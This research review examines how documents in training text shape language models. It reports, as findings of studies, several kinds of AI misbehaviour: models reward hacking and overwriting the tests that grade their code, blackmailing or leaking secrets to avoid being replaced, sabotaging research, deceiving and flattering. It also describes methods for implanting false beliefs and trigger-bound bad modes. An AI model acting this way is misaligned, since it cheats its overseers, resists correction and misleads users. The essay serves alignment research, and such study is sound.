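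Other labels also failed, such as those marking claims as fiction or as having a 3% probability of being true. In a smaller Qwen model, the belief rate rose from 12% to over 97% with every kind of label. All the models tested showed negation neglect, including GPT-4.1 and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

Two changes to the wording lowered the belief rate. Adding the true version of events, that Noah Lyles won the race, reduced it to 39.9%. Putting the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", nearly eliminated the effect, with rates of 0% and 7% for the two claims tested. The 7% was for a claim that an invented man was "not a dentist". The model denied that he was one when asked openly, but still wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank. The rate fell to 1.6% when the researchers stopped the model from learning to predict words related to dentistry,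 so mere association probably caused most of the 7%.

The most relevant experiment on dispositions trained models on transcripts of an assistant behaving badly, each with a warning that the model should not produce such responses. Qwen3-30B-A3B became misaligned about as often as it did after training on the same transcripts without warnings, especially on questions close to the training data. Not every model did, so this result is less general than the one for facts.

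### Why the warnings fail

The model could learn to predict these documents by making Sheeran's victory more likely everywhere, or only after a warning that the story is false. Mayne and colleagues think that training is biased towards the first solution. To test this, they trained a model on the documents together with 150 questions about the claim and answers that denied or ignored it. The model learned to deny the claim, and it predicted new documents of the same kind as well as a model that believed it (a loss of 1.12 in both cases, down from 2.00). When they removed the questions and continued training, belief quickly returned. So a solution that fits the documents without belief exists, but training on the documents alone does not preserve it. The researchers call the explanation partial because they don't know where the bias comes from. The first solution does resemble a constant vector,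 which also applies without conditions.

One objection is that pretraining corpora contain a lot of fiction, yet models know that Harry Potter is not real. If labels had no effect during pretraining, models should confuse novels with history far more than they do. The researchers reply that many other documents plainly describe Harry Potter as a character in books and films. In an unpublished test, they mixed equal numbers of documents that asserted a claim and documents that denied it within the sentence, and belief in the more outrageous claims fell to nearly zero.

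Critics also suspect the training method. The experiments used LoRA on thousands of documents about a single claim, whereas pretraining batches mix text on many subjects, much of it about the real winner of the race. Changing the size of the LoRA adapter made no difference, but no one has yet repeated the experiment with full pretraining. Warnings surrounding a false story are also rare on the web, so models may never have learned how to interpret them. A small attempt to teach this gave mixed or negative results. Retracted scientific papers would be a natural test, since they often stay online under a short notice. In rough early checks, some models repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about its subject, but mentioned the retraction when asked about the paper itself. However, they may have learned the conclusions from copies made before the retraction.

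Another suggestion is that it is reasonable to believe a claim that is denied so much, since people rarely deny a claim this insistently unless someone believes it. But the same reasoning would apply equally to "Sheeran did not win", which models learn correctly.

The wording of a denial may therefore matter more to a forecaster than its presence. A forecaster who counts examples of a behaviour could predict the effect of finetuning better by ignoring a warning at the top of a transcript than by subtracting the transcript as a negative example. But an essay in which the AI "did not deceive" its users should count as a negative example. The aligned documents from Tice and colleagues are closer to the essay, because the AI turns down the bad action within the story.

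### Word order, repetition and combined facts

The order in which a fact is stated also matters. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". When given the description, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time. When the training facts put the name first, the model could often give the description from the name, but it almost never gave the name from the description, and the right name was no more likely than a random one. Paraphrases in the same order, larger models and more data did not help. The same failure seems to occur with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33%.

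PMI is the same for x and y as for y and x, so it can't capture the effects of order. A sentence that starts with "AI assistants" and ends with "deceive their users" may affect an assistant more than one that starts with deception and ends with AI, even though both add one to the count. No one appears to have tested this for dispositions. A large corpus does not solve the reversal curse by itself, because many facts are rare. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) notes that the curse persists even with trillions of tokens, and greatly reduces it by also training on reversed text. The training objective matters too. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which was trained with a different objective, scored about 80% on one reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

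The effect of repetition is harder to judge, because most of these finetuning sets contain hundreds or thousands of documents about one subject. In their work on chatbots, Berglund and colleagues point out that a larger and more varied corpus could make a description harder to retrieve, or easier to use because the model has more knowledge of the world to connect it to. Huang and colleagues needed only four people per pairing, so the number of repetitions required varies with the task.

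Behaviour that depends on several documents is the hardest to produce. In one version of the chatbot experiment, the prompt named only the chatbot's maker, so the model had to combine "Latent AI makes Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German". The best model scored 9%. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models, including GPT-4o, failed to combine two newly learned facts without writing out their reasoning, but could sometimes combine a new fact with one learned in pretraining.

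Newer models are generally better at combining facts they already know. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and did better than the later Opus 4.5, so the ability does not improve with every release. Evans calls these results a notable update on earlier work. The models learned the tested facts in pretraining, as they would learn facts about an assistant, its maker and the habits of similar systems from a real corpus.

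## Synthetic documents about the assistant itself

Pangolin and the other chatbots were invented, but researchers have also written documents about the assistant that a model already is, or is about to become, and trained the model on thousands of them. This method, called synthetic document finetuning, lets an experimenter choose an association, put it into the training text and measure whether the assistant's behaviour changes to match.

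### From one description to thousands of documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the procedure:

1. The researchers start from a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the chosen claim is true. In one such world, the right temperature for baking a cake is 450°F instead of 350°F.
2. They condense the description into a list of key facts.
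3. For each fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as news articles or textbooks.
4. For each type, the language model proposes several specific documents.
5. It writes one or more documents from each idea, then criticises and revises them.
6. The researchers train the target model to predict these documents token by token, as if they were more pretraining text.

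*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact, 40 ideas per type and between 1 and 10 documents per idea. That gives 33,000 ideas and, at an average of 5.5 documents each, about 180,000 documents. Most experiments use fewer documents, typically 40,000 of about 500 tokens each, which cost around $80 to generate with a small Claude model.

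### How deeply the beliefs hold

To test whether a model uses an implanted claim or only repeats it, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The claims ranged from believable news to the idea that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For the claim about baking cakes, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.

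The models applied most of the claims in these indirect tasks. They also maintained the claims when told that their recent finetuning had taught them something false, and throughout a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Models given the claim in the prompt instead did about as well on the indirect tasks, but they often stopped maintaining it when challenged.

Training instilled the least plausible claims less firmly. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The model's apparent belief in the claim depended on the test, and an assistant's deceptiveness can too.

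The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. A classifier that had learned to separate true from false statements of general knowledge labelled most of the implanted claims as true. A stricter classifier, trained on a smaller model with 20 true and 20 false implanted claims, still identified most of the false ones. It failed only on the most plausible claims, such as invented events set after the model's training data ended.

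Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. This probability predicted how well training would implant the claim, with an R² near 0.6 on most tests. The model's ratings of the claim's plausibility were much less predictive. The effect of new documents therefore depends partly on the probabilities the model already assigns, which a count of the documents doesn't capture. The researchers fitted this relationship to the same 24 claims, so its accuracy on new ones is unknown.

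With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, greater variety barely changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on the indirect tasks. Attributing the claims to famous people and institutions made no difference. The claims usually began to have an effect between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens.

These were isolated facts, and a model can learn a fact such as a new oven temperature without any change to its character. Slocum and colleagues caution that values may behave differently.

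### Claude as a reward hacker

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues reported preliminary experiments on the disposition to reward hack. They wrote two sets of documents about Claude, neither of which contained examples of reward hacking. In one set, Claude "will ALWAYS reward hack when given the chance"; in the other, it never does and puts the user's intentions first.

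The researchers trained several base models on one set or the other. These included a series of internal models from S to XL and a separate Haiku model. The main test used tasks with a temptation to cheat. In one, the model had to write a persuasive phone review from a list of specifications, and the answer counted as a hack if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down its faults. All the examples in the prompt showed honest work. Another model judged both the answers and the private reasoning that preceded them.

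| | Before | After documents in which Claude hacks | After documents in which it never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, XL | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Results were less consistent in the smaller models. Documents about a hacking Claude raised the hacking rate at every size except L, and the researchers could not explain the exception. The opposite documents lowered the rate at every size except S, which often failed to stay on the task at all. Some criteria were loose enough for an honest answer to meet them, so the differences between models are more meaningful than the absolute rates.

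Hacking went up after training on one set and down after training on the other, although both sets used words related to AI and reward hacking about equally often, and far more often than Wikipedia does. What the documents claimed about Claude must therefore have mattered. If reading about reward hacking were enough to cause it, both sets should have raised the rate, and if training on short machine-written documents had damaged the models in some general way, both sets should have had similar effects. Negation neglect should be a minor problem here, because the denial is part of the claim itself. A forecaster who counted only how often "Claude" and "reward hacking" appeared would have had no basis for predicting opposite changes.

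But the reasoning scores suggest that the topic has its own effect. Both sets made the models reason about reward more often, even the set in which Claude never hacks. Hu and colleagues attribute this to documents arguing that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. The XL model apparently learned from these documents to think about reward more and to hack less.

The sets were not perfectly matched. The researchers compared only single-word frequencies, so the sets could still differ in which words appeared together. The pro-hacking set was also larger, at 150 million tokens against 92 million, and had three extra facts that linked pursuing reward to hacking. The size difference probably matters little, because most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens. The extra facts are harder to rule out as a cause, especially of the reasoning scores.

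The researchers then gave the Haiku models reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers, to see the effects in models that could follow instructions. The model trained on pro-hacking documents was more deceptive and sycophantic than the others. In 0.09% of cases, it also tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code, compared with 0.02% for the model trained without documents and 0.01% for the one trained on anti-hacking documents.

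More realistic post-training brought these overwriting attempts back to about zero. It also removed the extra deception, except under one method, which left deceptive reasoning at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Small differences in ordinary reward hacking and sycophancy sometimes remained. The researchers tested supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning separately, and expect a normal pipeline using both to remove more of these effects.

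A model that behaves normally after post-training can also still respond differently to the next stage of training. In another experiment, all the models reasoned very little about reward after supervised finetuning. Hu and colleagues then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded both hacks and honest solutions. Hacking increased in all of them, but the model trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward far more often than the others.

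### Choosing what the finetuning teaches

If documents can affect what a model learns from later training, a developer could use them to shape that learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested this using two model specs, which are written accounts of how a developer wants its model to behave and why. Both specs recommended the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one justified them by a preference for affordable things and the other by a preference for American things. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then finetuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

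The first model went on to prefer affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The finetuning data was identical for both models, so it could not account for the difference.

The arithmetic from the forum example shows how this could work. Suppose a model gives equal weight to two possible assistants, one that values affordability and one that values American things, and expects either to choose cream cheese over Brie 70% of the time. Finetuning on that choice leaves the weights equal, however many examples it uses. If the documents first raise the affordability assistant's probability of choosing cream cheese to 90%, each independent example multiplies the odds of that assistant over the other by 0.9/0.7, and ten examples multiply them by about 12.

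The experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer than any other to choosing how a model generalizes by choosing an association in its training text. Someone forecasting from a natural corpus has to find out which traits go together, but Li and colleagues wrote documents linking cheese to a particular value. After further training on cheese data, the model adopted that value. They could therefore predict the direction in which each model would generalize, but not how strongly. Part of the effect didn't depend on the cheese data, because the documents also discussed the values directly. Models trained on the documents and then given only general chat training shifted in the same direction, but less.

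The same method also worked on more serious behaviour. In this test, the model runs a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The researchers started from finished chat models and used documents about a spec that drew partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence and explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The finetuning consisted of short conversations without any email or tools.

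| Share of harmful actions | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Finetuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then finetuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the finetuning came close to this result alone. With the documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times less finetuning data to reach the same rate. This advantage can disappear with enough data. When Qwen3 was given up to 80,000 conversations with reasoning, it did about as well without the documents, and both versions were near zero.

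The reasons in the spec mattered as well as the rules. Li and colleagues compared a spec of five bare rules with one that added explanations of the values behind the rules and one that added more detailed rules. They matched the amount of training text across all three. After training on the bare rules, Qwen2.5 twisted its own safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases. Detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explanations to 2%.

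However, the control that documents provide is fragile. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that changing 2% of the finetuning examples to favour a competing motive could override the effect of 190 million tokens of documents.

Training on documents is also less effective at breaking an association than at making one. Models that learn to reward hack often become misaligned in other ways. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws. Afterwards, the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debate. They then taught it to cheat by training it on coding problems with incorrect tests.

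The documents backfired. The four models trained on them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five models that learned to cheat without them. Inoculation prompting, which here meant adding a line to the training prompt that described hacking as acceptable, prevented the misalignment. In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking to particular ethical stances, and models that learned to hack adopted those stances.

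Their explanation is that the cheese experiment and the ethical stances added new links, while the failed documents had to overcome an existing link between cheating and bad character. The belief tests did not detect this, since they were mostly the same kinds that Slocum and colleagues had used. To predict the effect of a set of documents, a forecaster therefore needs to know which associations the model already has, and asking the model for its opinion may not reveal them.

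### A constitution and stories about good AIs

Anthropic uses synthetic documents in training its commercial models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, and the researchers concluded that in less familiar situations the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research in a test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

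They therefore tried to change those expectations by training a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that live up to it. They then finetuned the model on ordinary chats. With a large set of such documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not written around blackmail or similar tests, so the model had to generalize much further than the models that Tice and colleagues trained on close matches to their questions.

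The researchers used one type of document to try to create a correlation between traits directly, by claiming that AIs which follow the constitution in one respect also follow it in others. They had more success with documents that imitated blog posts, papers and podcasts, or discussed the constitution at length. They think these worked better because they explore the details instead of giving instructions. Stating that traits go together may teach a correlation less effectively than providing many varied texts in which they do.

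The blackmail rate also kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens, although the smaller collections differed somewhat in content. Adding about 12,000 stories in which the AI handles criticism calmly and sets healthy boundaries lowered the rates of blackmail and other misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these psychological skills mattered, or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked as well.

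Experiments with chat data show more clearly which content matters. The researchers finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant turned down temptations much like those in the tests. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for declining, it fell to about 3%. Both datasets showed the right action every time, so counting good actions would not have predicted the difference. Training on a dataset in which the assistant advises people about their own dilemmas produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens, about a tenth the size of the first dataset.

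Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught models the contents of the constitution better than chats did. When they turned the same documents into questions and answers, the models remembered less and made up more. They suggest that a model learns facts from documents but may learn from chats that the assistant tends to invent things. Experiments by Slocum and colleagues point to a possible simpler explanation, since chats worked as well as documents when the model learned to predict both the questions and the answers, and did worse only when it learned to predict the answers alone.

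Even after training on good documents about Claude, a model may not entirely identify with Claude. Models trained this way gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. The gap was still present in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product, so a forecast based on text about Claude has to allow for it.

### Compassion for animals

*Alignment midtraining for animals* describes documents designed explicitly around co-occurrence. A template combined randomly chosen institutions, subjects and document types, while phrases such as "welfare considerations" and "sentient beings" recurred across the documents. The documents portrayed concern for animals as something that competent institutions have and that leads to better results, but never told the reader to care about animals.

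On a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on about 2,500 such documents scored 76.8%. A version trained on a similar number of compassionate questions and answers scored 40.4%. The documents had an advantage in this comparison because they contained 5.12 million tokens of relevant text, while the questions and answers contained 0.19 million.

The advantage did not last. After 2,500 ordinary instruction examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

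A second experiment compared two sets of documents about compassion for animals. One described AI systems that were trained to be helpful, harmless and honest and naturally developed empathy for animals. The other praised concern for animals but never mentioned AI. The first set produced a noticeably more compassionate assistant, as the Persona Selection Model would predict. A model trained on documents about animals also showed more compassion for humans than one trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned people.

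The score also depended on which model wrote the documents. With identical templates and the same intended association, documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, while those from Grok 4 Fast and Claude Haiku 4.5 led to 37.3% and 38.4%. Each figure may rest on a single training run, but if the gap is real, wording, detail or other features that nobody chose can change the score by nine points.

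### How this text differs from an ordinary corpus

All these experiments use training text that is far more concentrated on one topic than web text is. Hu and colleagues trained on 150 million tokens about one tendency of one assistant, repeated three times with nothing else mixed in. If the same documents were spread through the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3, they would make up about one token in 40,000. Slocum and colleagues mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, but half the documents were still about the implanted claim.

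Dense training without the web pages also made models sometimes bring up the implanted claim in conversations that had little to do with it. For example, a model trained on a false story about an ALS drug might mention the drug when asked for career advice in health policy. Adding web pages reduced this, as did placing a special marker before each synthetic document so that the model could learn to associate the topic with the marker. A test of behaviour after very dense training may therefore partly measure how readily the model brings up the subject.

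The documents are also unusually consistent because every document in a synthetic set is based on the same description, whereas real articles about AI contradict one another. Wang and colleagues discovered how much this consistency matters by accident. Because of a bug, they at first generated drafts without giving the writing model the universe context, and some drafts contradicted it. Revising those drafts greatly strengthened the implanted beliefs, but revision made only a modest difference after they fixed the bug. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that removing contradictions and stating the claim more directly helped much more than making documents realistic.

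The third difference is that synthetic documents usually come at the end of pretraining or later, so the model learns little else before the test. This can make the immediate effect large but easier for post-training to undo, as in the experiments by Tice and colleagues.

All three differences probably make synthetic documents more powerful per token than natural text about the same subject, at least at first. The doubling of reward hacking in the XL model is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect of web articles about reward hacking. The effects of natural text could last longer, however, because it shapes the model from the start of pretraining.

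## Whether the effects survive further training and realistic tests

Most of the experiments so far tested models soon after training on the documents, often with questions close to what the documents described. A commercial assistant goes through much more training afterwards, and its users give it tasks that none of the documents described. Several groups have tried to find the limits of the documents' effects.

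### From multiple-choice questions to realistic tasks

Researchers at OpenAI started from a model that had finished ordinary pretraining and was about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AIs that Tice and colleagues had released, and another on 230,000 of the documents about misaligned AIs, with about 340 million tokens in each set. A third copy skipped this stage. All three copies then went through the same supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, and they ended up about equally capable.

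On the original study's multiple-choice questions, the model trained on text about aligned AIs did best and the one trained on text about misaligned AIs did worst, as predicted. But all three models chose the aligned action much more often than in the original study, and the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions, which had no matching training documents.

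The predicted order did not hold in the seven chat tests. One test took real ChatGPT conversations that tend to produce deception and had the model write the next reply. Another gave the model a chance to make a system more efficient by removing its safety checks. The model trained on documents about aligned AIs and the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs scored about the same on five of the seven tests. The first did better on a blackmail test, but the second did better on a test of sustained concern for human well-being.

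The researchers also ran agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task in several steps instead of only answering a question. These gave the models chances to break rules secretly or to cheat on impossible coding problems. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The model trained on text about aligned AIs did best on the tests of collusion and log falsification, but worst on the Long Document Verification test.

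A forecast based on the documents would have correctly predicted the results on the multiple-choice questions but not most of the other results. Its largest error would have been to predict that training on documents about misaligned AIs makes the model worse than training on no documents at all. On every chat test, the model trained on those documents scored at least as well as the model trained without documents.

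The researchers tentatively attribute this to salience. Both sets of documents discuss AI alignment at length, which may have mattered more than whether the AI in them behaved well. They also suggest that a model familiar with alignment failures may need fewer examples to learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning, much as training on text from 4chan made toxicity easier to suppress. Alternatively, the documents may have taught the models to recognise alignment tests, which would raise their scores without improving their behaviour elsewhere. The researchers did not check for this.

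The experiment has other limits. The post-training included no safety training, and safety training might have strengthened the documents' effect or hidden it. The researchers used only one collection of documents and added it at only one point. The collection's 340 million tokens may also be too few. In the original study, the models given such documents throughout pretraining saw about 16 times as many tokens of them.

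The constitution documents and stories from Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% even though they were also very different from the blackmail test, so the distance between the training documents and the test can't be the whole explanation. Those documents describe a whole character and its reasons, while the ones OpenAI used mostly show an AI making one choice. Training on scenarios much like a test can also have very narrow effects. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the training scenarios.

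### Two motives that fit the same examples

Baines and colleagues studied what happens when later training does not determine a model's motive. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can follow a charter or maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. Under the charter, price is irrelevant, and a crew qualifies only if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage requires. The clerk then chooses the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, using further rules to break ties.

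In one finetuning example, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. Kest is the only crew skilled enough, and its quote is 405 coins, against 510 for the next cheapest crew. A clerk with either motive would choose Kest, so the example gives no evidence about which motive the clerk has.

The main experiment used GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters. The researchers trained one copy on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, another on the same amount about clerks who maximise profit, and a third on unrelated text. After general instruction training, each copy learned the task from 8,192 examples. The researchers tested the models on voyages where following the charter means choosing a different crew from the one that maximises profit. The charter's crew costs about one and a half times as much on average. The table shows how often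 each model followed the charter.

| Documents | All examples fit both motives | 2% of examples favour profit | 2% of examples favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| About profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When every example fitted both motives, the documents decided what the model learned from them, as in the experiment on cheese preferences from *Model Spec Midtraining*. But that earlier result turns out to vary a great deal between models. Baines and colleagues approximately reproduced it in six models, and measured how much the documents and the cheese conversations achieved together beyond the sum of their separate effects. For a trait T, this is

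T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

A positive value means that the documents changed what the model learned from the conversations. Of the 12 combinations of model and trait, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had the largest effect for pro-American values (0.16) but none for affordability, while Mistral Nemo showed the reverse, with an effect of 0.20 for affordability. Predictions based on only one of these models would have been wrong about several of the others.

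The second column of results is worse for forecasting. Only 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit, yet they reduced charter-following from 90% to 13%. A forecast based on 190 million tokens of documents would have been off by 77 percentage points.

Part of the reason is that the other 8,028 examples fit both motives, so only the 164 distinguish between them. But the 164 also weakened the influence of the documents, in addition to outweighing it. With ambiguous examples alone, the charter documents multiplied the odds of following the charter by about 15, compared with unrelated text. If documents and examples contributed independently, as in the forum arithmetic, that factor would have stayed at 15 when the 164 were included, and the charter model would have followed the charter about 45% of the time. It did so 13% of the time, which corresponds to a factor of about 3.

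Training on more documents about the charter hardly helped. With a billion tokens of them, the model still followed the charter only 17% of the time after the same finetuning. Two smaller models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, and in a 4-billion-parameter model the documents had no effect, however many were used. The 164 examples also made the model sensitive to price. With only ambiguous examples, it kept following the charter as the charter's choice became more expensive, but it did this much less when the 164 examples were included. Most of these results come from a single training run each, and the task is much simpler than the situations safety researchers worry about.

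The documents provided more protection in another test from *Model Spec Midtraining*, in which a model running a company's email can do harm to avoid being replaced. Baines and colleagues swapped some of the finetuning conversations for ones that contradicted the spec.

| Contradictory conversations, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions with documents | Harmful actions without documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
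| 2% | 31% | 65% |

When 20% of the conversations were contradictory, the model trained on documents returned to 67%, the original chat model's rate. Qwen3-32B was less sensitive, returning to its original rate only when 80% were contradictory. These results likely differ from the trading task's in part because the remaining conversations here supported the spec, while the remaining trading examples were neutral. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how much of the finetuning data conflicts with the documents and what the rest supports.

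A developer might also use documents to limit the damage from bad finetuning data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AIs behave badly only in a special mode, marked by a newly invented token. After ordinary chat training, they finetuned the model on risky advice, with a prompt that placed it in that mode. Outside the mode, it gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but no documents. On broader tests, misalignment was 17% with the documents and 41% without them.

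The documents can shape what a model learns even from thousands of harmful examples. But the result did not hold reliably in related models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Prompts that merely resembled the training prompts also brought back some of the bad behaviour, so the models learned a less clean boundary than someone would have predicted from the documents alone. Inoculation prompting, which needs no documents, reduced risky advice further than the documents did and performed about as well on the broader tests.

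### Rules that nobody demonstrates

Developers hope that documents will teach a model how to act in situations that developers can't demonstrate. To test this, Baines and colleagues finetuned models on examples that all favoured the charter, but only five of its seven rules for choosing crews ever decided the answer. The other two, the weekly limit on voyages and one of the tie-breakers, appeared in the documents but never affected an example.

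All the models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, including those trained on unrelated text. On the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 19% of the time without the charter documents and 53% with them, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 went from 26% to 37%. A forecaster who assumed that a model would follow all seven rules because the documents describe them would have been wrong on these two about half the time, even for GLM-4.5-Air.

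Some of the documents' effect also came from worked examples, in which a clerk applies the charter to particular crews. When the researchers replaced the worked examples for the two undemonstrated rules with general descriptions, the gain on those rules shrank in both models. For a smaller Gemma model finetuned on ambiguous examples, they replaced the worked examples for every rule. The revised documents raised charter-following from 22% to 37%, while the originals raised it to 65%. Both sets of documents had the same subject and number of tokens, so someone counting charter documents would have predicted no difference. The effect of worked examples may help explain why the documents from Tice and colleagues, which show an AI making a choice, affected answers to multiple-choice questions more than rewritten novels did.

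Finetuning can even weaken knowledge that it doesn't contradict. In another experiment, the documents described an imaginary language called Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and the operator "and" is written in capitals. The researchers then finetuned models on correct programs that used four of the new rules but never needed four others.

| Undemonstrated rules followed | Before finetuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
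|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Over the same finetuning, use of the four demonstrated rules rose to between 83% and 91%. Perhaps the models learned that a Python 4 program looks like ordinary Python except for the four changes they kept seeing. Baines and colleagues found the decline in use of the undemonstrated rules surprising, and a forecast from the documents would have missed it, because the finetuning data contained no instruction to drop those rules. In a later experiment, a reasoning model practised writing Python 4 through reinforcement learning, and its use of the undemonstrated rules rose instead, but only to about 20%.

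### What later training rewards, and how much of it there is

All the main trading results used supervised finetuning. When Baines and colleagues taught the ambiguous task to a Gemma 4 model by reinforcement learning, the charter documents had a much weaker effect. The documents raised charter-following by 34% under supervised finetuning, but by 8% under reinforcement learning without written reasoning, where the model mostly chose the cheapest crew. With written reasoning, the documents gave a moderate advantage at the start, which shrank slightly during training.

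Reinforcement learning rewards any method that reaches the right answer. Comparing prices may be easier for a model than applying the charter's rules in order, so training could favour the profit motive even though the rewards were neutral between the two motives.

Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a small Claude model, some with documents about the constitution and some without, then gave all of them reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions trained on the documents kept their lead over the others and continued to improve. The rewards favoured the same conduct as the documents, whereas OpenAI's rewards were for mathematics, code and reasoning. The two results are compatible if the documents' effects last best when later rewards favour the same conduct. The studies also differ in their models, documents and tests, so a direct comparison is still needed to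 test this explanation.

Training on unrelated material can also weaken an effect. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, took two finished versions of Qwen3-32B from *Model Spec Midtraining*. Both had learned to avoid harmful actions, one through finetuning alone and the other through training on documents followed by finetuning. They trained both further on general instructions paired with Qwen3-32B's own answers. At the worst point, the first version had lost 88% of its improvement and the second had lost 39%.

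Each figure comes from one run, but the difference suggests that documents can make good behaviour last longer even when finetuning alone is enough to produce it. A forecast based only on conflicting text would have predicted no loss of that behaviour in either version.

By contrast, *Alignment midtraining for animals* found that the advantage of its documents had disappeared after finetuning on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. That study used only a small set of documents, and no finetuning reinforced the compassion they described. Commercial models are finetuned on far more than 5,000 examples, so a forecaster would need to know how the effect fades over much longer training, which neither experiment measures.

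### The values of Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3's developer has published the model at every stage, which makes it possible to follow these effects through a real post-training process. Researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter version from each stage 43,960 questions whose answers favour one of two values, such as goal orientation or age-appropriateness. They used the answers to rank 265 values, much as chess ratings rank players by who beats whom.

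The base model readily complied with harmful requests. The first round of supervised finetuning, on worked reasoning, changed the ranking of values somewhat. The second round, on instructions, changed it much more and raised safety-related values, probably because the data included examples written for safety. Preference training then lowered those values again and raised others, such as luxury and sexual freedom. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

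A forecast based only on the pretraining corpus would have missed both large changes. Someone who had also read the safety examples in the finetuning data would still have expected a safer final model than preference training produced.

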